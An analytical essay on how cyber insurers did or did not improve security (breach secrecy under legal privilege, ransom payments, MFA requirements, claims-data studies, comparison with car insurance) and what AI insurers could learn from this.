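*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) argues that insurers paid for the secrecy that kept them from learning from breaches. After a breach, an insurer typically offers the customer a list of approved lawyers and investigators. If a lawyer hires the investigators, American law can keep their findings out of a later lawsuit. The paper draws on interviews with more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, refused to give insurers written findings and increasingly asked for no final report.

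As a result, an insurer might pay for an investigation without learning which protections had failed. The interviews are good evidence that lawyers do this and of their reasons, but they don't show how often it happens or how many later attacks it allowed. Putting lawyers in charge is certainly common. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020.

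Some policies also reimburse ransoms. Paying may be the cheapest choice for one victim and its insurer, but it finances attacks on other companies. An insurer with a tenth of the market would bear only about a tenth of the insured cost of those later attacks. Ransom payments rose sharply, according to figures from a company that negotiates with the gangs. But almost half of the policies in the study of filings excluded ransoms, and the payment figures don't show how much of the increase insurance caused. It is plausible that reimbursing ransoms encourages attacks, but the evidence is much weaker than for the complaint about pricing.

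### What insurers did after 2020

The ransomware losses led insurers to refuse cover to companies without multi-factor authentication or endpoint detection, software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack. Riedenstein credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s, but these demands seem to have become widespread only after the losses. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and reduced the ransomware surge if reinsurers and industry bodies had insisted on minimum standards.

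Insurers also began to check security themselves. Some now scan a customer's systems over the internet, as an attacker would, and warn the customer about weaknesses. Others get information about security settings from cloud companies. Woods and Wolff report that one insurance technology company's warnings led to a 65 percent drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. The drop is impressive because claims across the industry were rising that year. But without a similar group of customers who got no warnings, it is hard to say how much of the drop the warnings caused.

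In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout answers Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout accepts that questionnaires worked badly but argues that continuous scanning and the new minimum requirements show that insurers can learn. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable overall, so insurers must be fairly good at pricing the market as a whole, even if they misjudge individual customers.

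Trout's longer paper attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when millions of people suddenly worked from home on poorly protected computers. The pandemic probably made the losses worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because loss ratios had already risen in 2019 at most of the large insurers that Woods and Wolff list. Schwarcz and Wolff also date the jump in ransomware claims to 2019.

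Trout also points out that cyber insurers' loss ratio fell to 32.4 percent in 2017, the year of WannaCry and of NotPetya, which cost insurers about $3 billion. Some of the NotPetya claims were on property policies, so this is weaker support than it seems. In any case, insurers can profit by charging enough, even if their customers don't become harder to hack.

Trout largely agrees with the critics about secrecy and wants laws that require more disclosure, citing breach notification laws as a success. But those laws also gave people a reason to sue, which is why insurers wanted lawyers involved so early. The laws require companies to reveal that a breach happened but little about its cause. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a better-targeted rule that would keep investigators' advice confidential, whether or not a lawyer had hired them, and require companies to disclose specific technical evidence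 about the attack.

Wolff sounded somewhat more hopeful in *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims, businesses consider how*, a May 2026 article carried by Tufts Now. Wolff wrote that cyber insurers were able to give better security advice as data improved. Wolff also credited regulation, which became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline.

### Safer controls or safer companies?

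The best evidence on which protections work comes from Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the insurance broker Marsh. Its 2023 report *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched the company's records of cyber claims with clients' answers to questionnaires about their own security. Automated hardening, which applies secure settings to computers without relying on staff, ranked well ahead of every other protection, according to Marsh McLennan's announcement (2023).

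A later Marsh McLennan study compared claims with 12 protections that insurers commonly ask about. It found that companies that regularly rehearse their response to an attack were 13 percent less likely to suffer a serious one.

These studies are clearly better than guesswork, but they compare companies that chose different protections. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have a 2 percent yearly chance of a claim, while the other half are careless and have a 6 percent chance. If 80 percent of the careful companies and 20 percent of the careless ones use a protection that does nothing, its users will have a claim rate of 2.8 percent and everyone else a rate of 5.2 percent, so the protection will seem to cut claims by almost half.

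The result for rehearsals may partly reflect this. Practising for an attack can help a company contain one before it becomes serious, but it does little to keep criminals out. Companies that rehearse also probably do many other things well.

Marsh McLennan has also studied security scores that don't depend on customers' own answers. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes a comparison of thousands of organisations that had suffered an attack with others that had not. The comparison found that 14 of the measurements Bitsight sells correlated with attacks. Outside measurements avoid the problem of dishonest answers, but careful companies still do many things well at once, which makes it hard to tell which of those things prevent attacks.

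Insurers could run a better test with their own records. When an insurer starts to require multi-factor authentication at renewal, customers that renew in January have to adopt it months before customers that renew in December. If the two groups were otherwise similar, a lower claim rate among the January customers during the months in between would be good evidence that the requirement worked. Duong and Scott similarly used changes in the IIHS award's requirements to measure the award's effect on car sales.

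It may not matter to an insurer choosing customers whether a protection prevents attacks or just identifies careful companies, since the insurer pays less in claims either way. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because if a protection only identifies careful companies, requiring it of everyone else would cost money and prevent no attacks. Multi-factor authentication plainly has some protective value, since a stolen password is less useful to a thief who needs something else to log in. But we lack a good estimate of how many losses insurers prevented by requiring it.

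### How cyber insurance compares with car insurance

Cyber insurance met some of the conditions that helped car insurers improve safety, but few of them fully.

| Condition | Cars | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers bear the losses | They pay something towards most crashes | They pay about 28 percent of an insured company's losses in an average breach |
| Losses are mostly independent | One crash rarely causes another | Usually, but a flaw in shared software can affect thousands of customers |
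| Insurers pool claims | HLDI has done so since 1972 | Large insurers formed a shared data company in 2021 |
| The product stays the same | A design lasts for years | Networks change and attackers adapt |
| A test predicts harm | Good crash ratings go with fewer deaths | Some protections and outside scans go with fewer claims |
| Buyers or makers respond | Ratings affect sales and designs | Insurers mostly press customers, not software makers |

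The share of losses that insurers pay probably wasn't the main obstacle, since car insurers fund crash tests even though they pay only a small part of the cost of a death. But cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, so an insurer that invested in prevention could lose much of the benefit to its reinsurer and its rivals.

Cyber insurers have no equivalent of IIHS. One insurer closed its subsidiary that researched information risks in the early 2000s, and Woods and Moore knew of no similar body that the industry had funded since. They think competition law would probably stop insurers from jointly setting a security standard and making one another enforce it. IIHS largely avoids that problem because it publishes ratings and lets each insurer decide how to use them. Cyber insurers were free to pool their claims data, but they didn't form a shared data company, CyberAcuView,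 until more than 20 years after the first policies.

The difference in whom insurers press may matter even more. Cyber insurers press thousands of customers to set up their own networks properly, when they could have compared software products as HLDI compares cars. One insurance technology company found that customers using Google Workspace had the fewest incidents, and an institute could investigate and publish results like this. The explanation might be that careful companies prefer Google's product, but a larger pool of claims would help researchers check that.

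Since 2014, about 20 security companies have taken on part of the risk themselves by offering warranties that pay customers if the product fails to stop certain attacks. These warranties often cover less than they appear to. Two of the $1 million warranties pay at most $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer would need 1,000 infected machines to collect the full amount. A salesperson at one company proudly told a researcher that it had never paid a claim, but Woods and Wolff found it implausible that none of its customers had been attacked.

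### What AI insurers could avoid

Some of these failures came from the nature of cyber risk. Criminals change their methods when companies improve their defences, so last year's claims can be a poor guide to next year's attacks. Large companies also have unusual networks that are hard to compare. AI insurers will face both problems when criminals attack or misuse AI, and a shared database would not remove them. Trout expects less of this adaptation in AI accidents, since nobody is trying to evade a clinic's safeguards when its chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this difference but think AI changes too quickly for it to help insurers much outside narrow uses.

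Insurers and governments could have avoided other problems. Secrecy is the clearest example, because it depends heavily on American litigation. Woods told The Stack that extreme secrecy is much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. British companies face the same criminals and use much the same software. An AI insurer in the United States could easily face the same problem if the clinic's lawyer told investigators not to write down why the chatbot failed.

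Congress could also have required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents sooner, but it waited until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the government waited because it expected insurers to collect the data. They praise California for already requiring AI developers to report risks and safeguards. Trout also supports the California law, so the two sides agree more about reporting than about what insurers would do with the reports.

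Trout and colleagues think AI companies could share data more easily than victims of hacking can. A record of how often a model invents answers doesn't help criminals break into computer systems, though sharing it could still lead to a lawsuit.

Competition on price and convenience is the hardest failure to classify. Trout and colleagues call the industry's lack of cooperation a choice, and in a sense it was, since car insurers managed to cooperate. But while claims were low, each cyber insurer had a good reason to ask applicants fewer questions than its rivals did. AI insurers will have the same reason during their first profitable years. Reinsurers are probably best placed to stop them, because they could refuse to share the risk of any insurer that doesn't require basic safeguards. Cyber reinsurers had that power for years but seem to have made little use of it before the ransomware losses.
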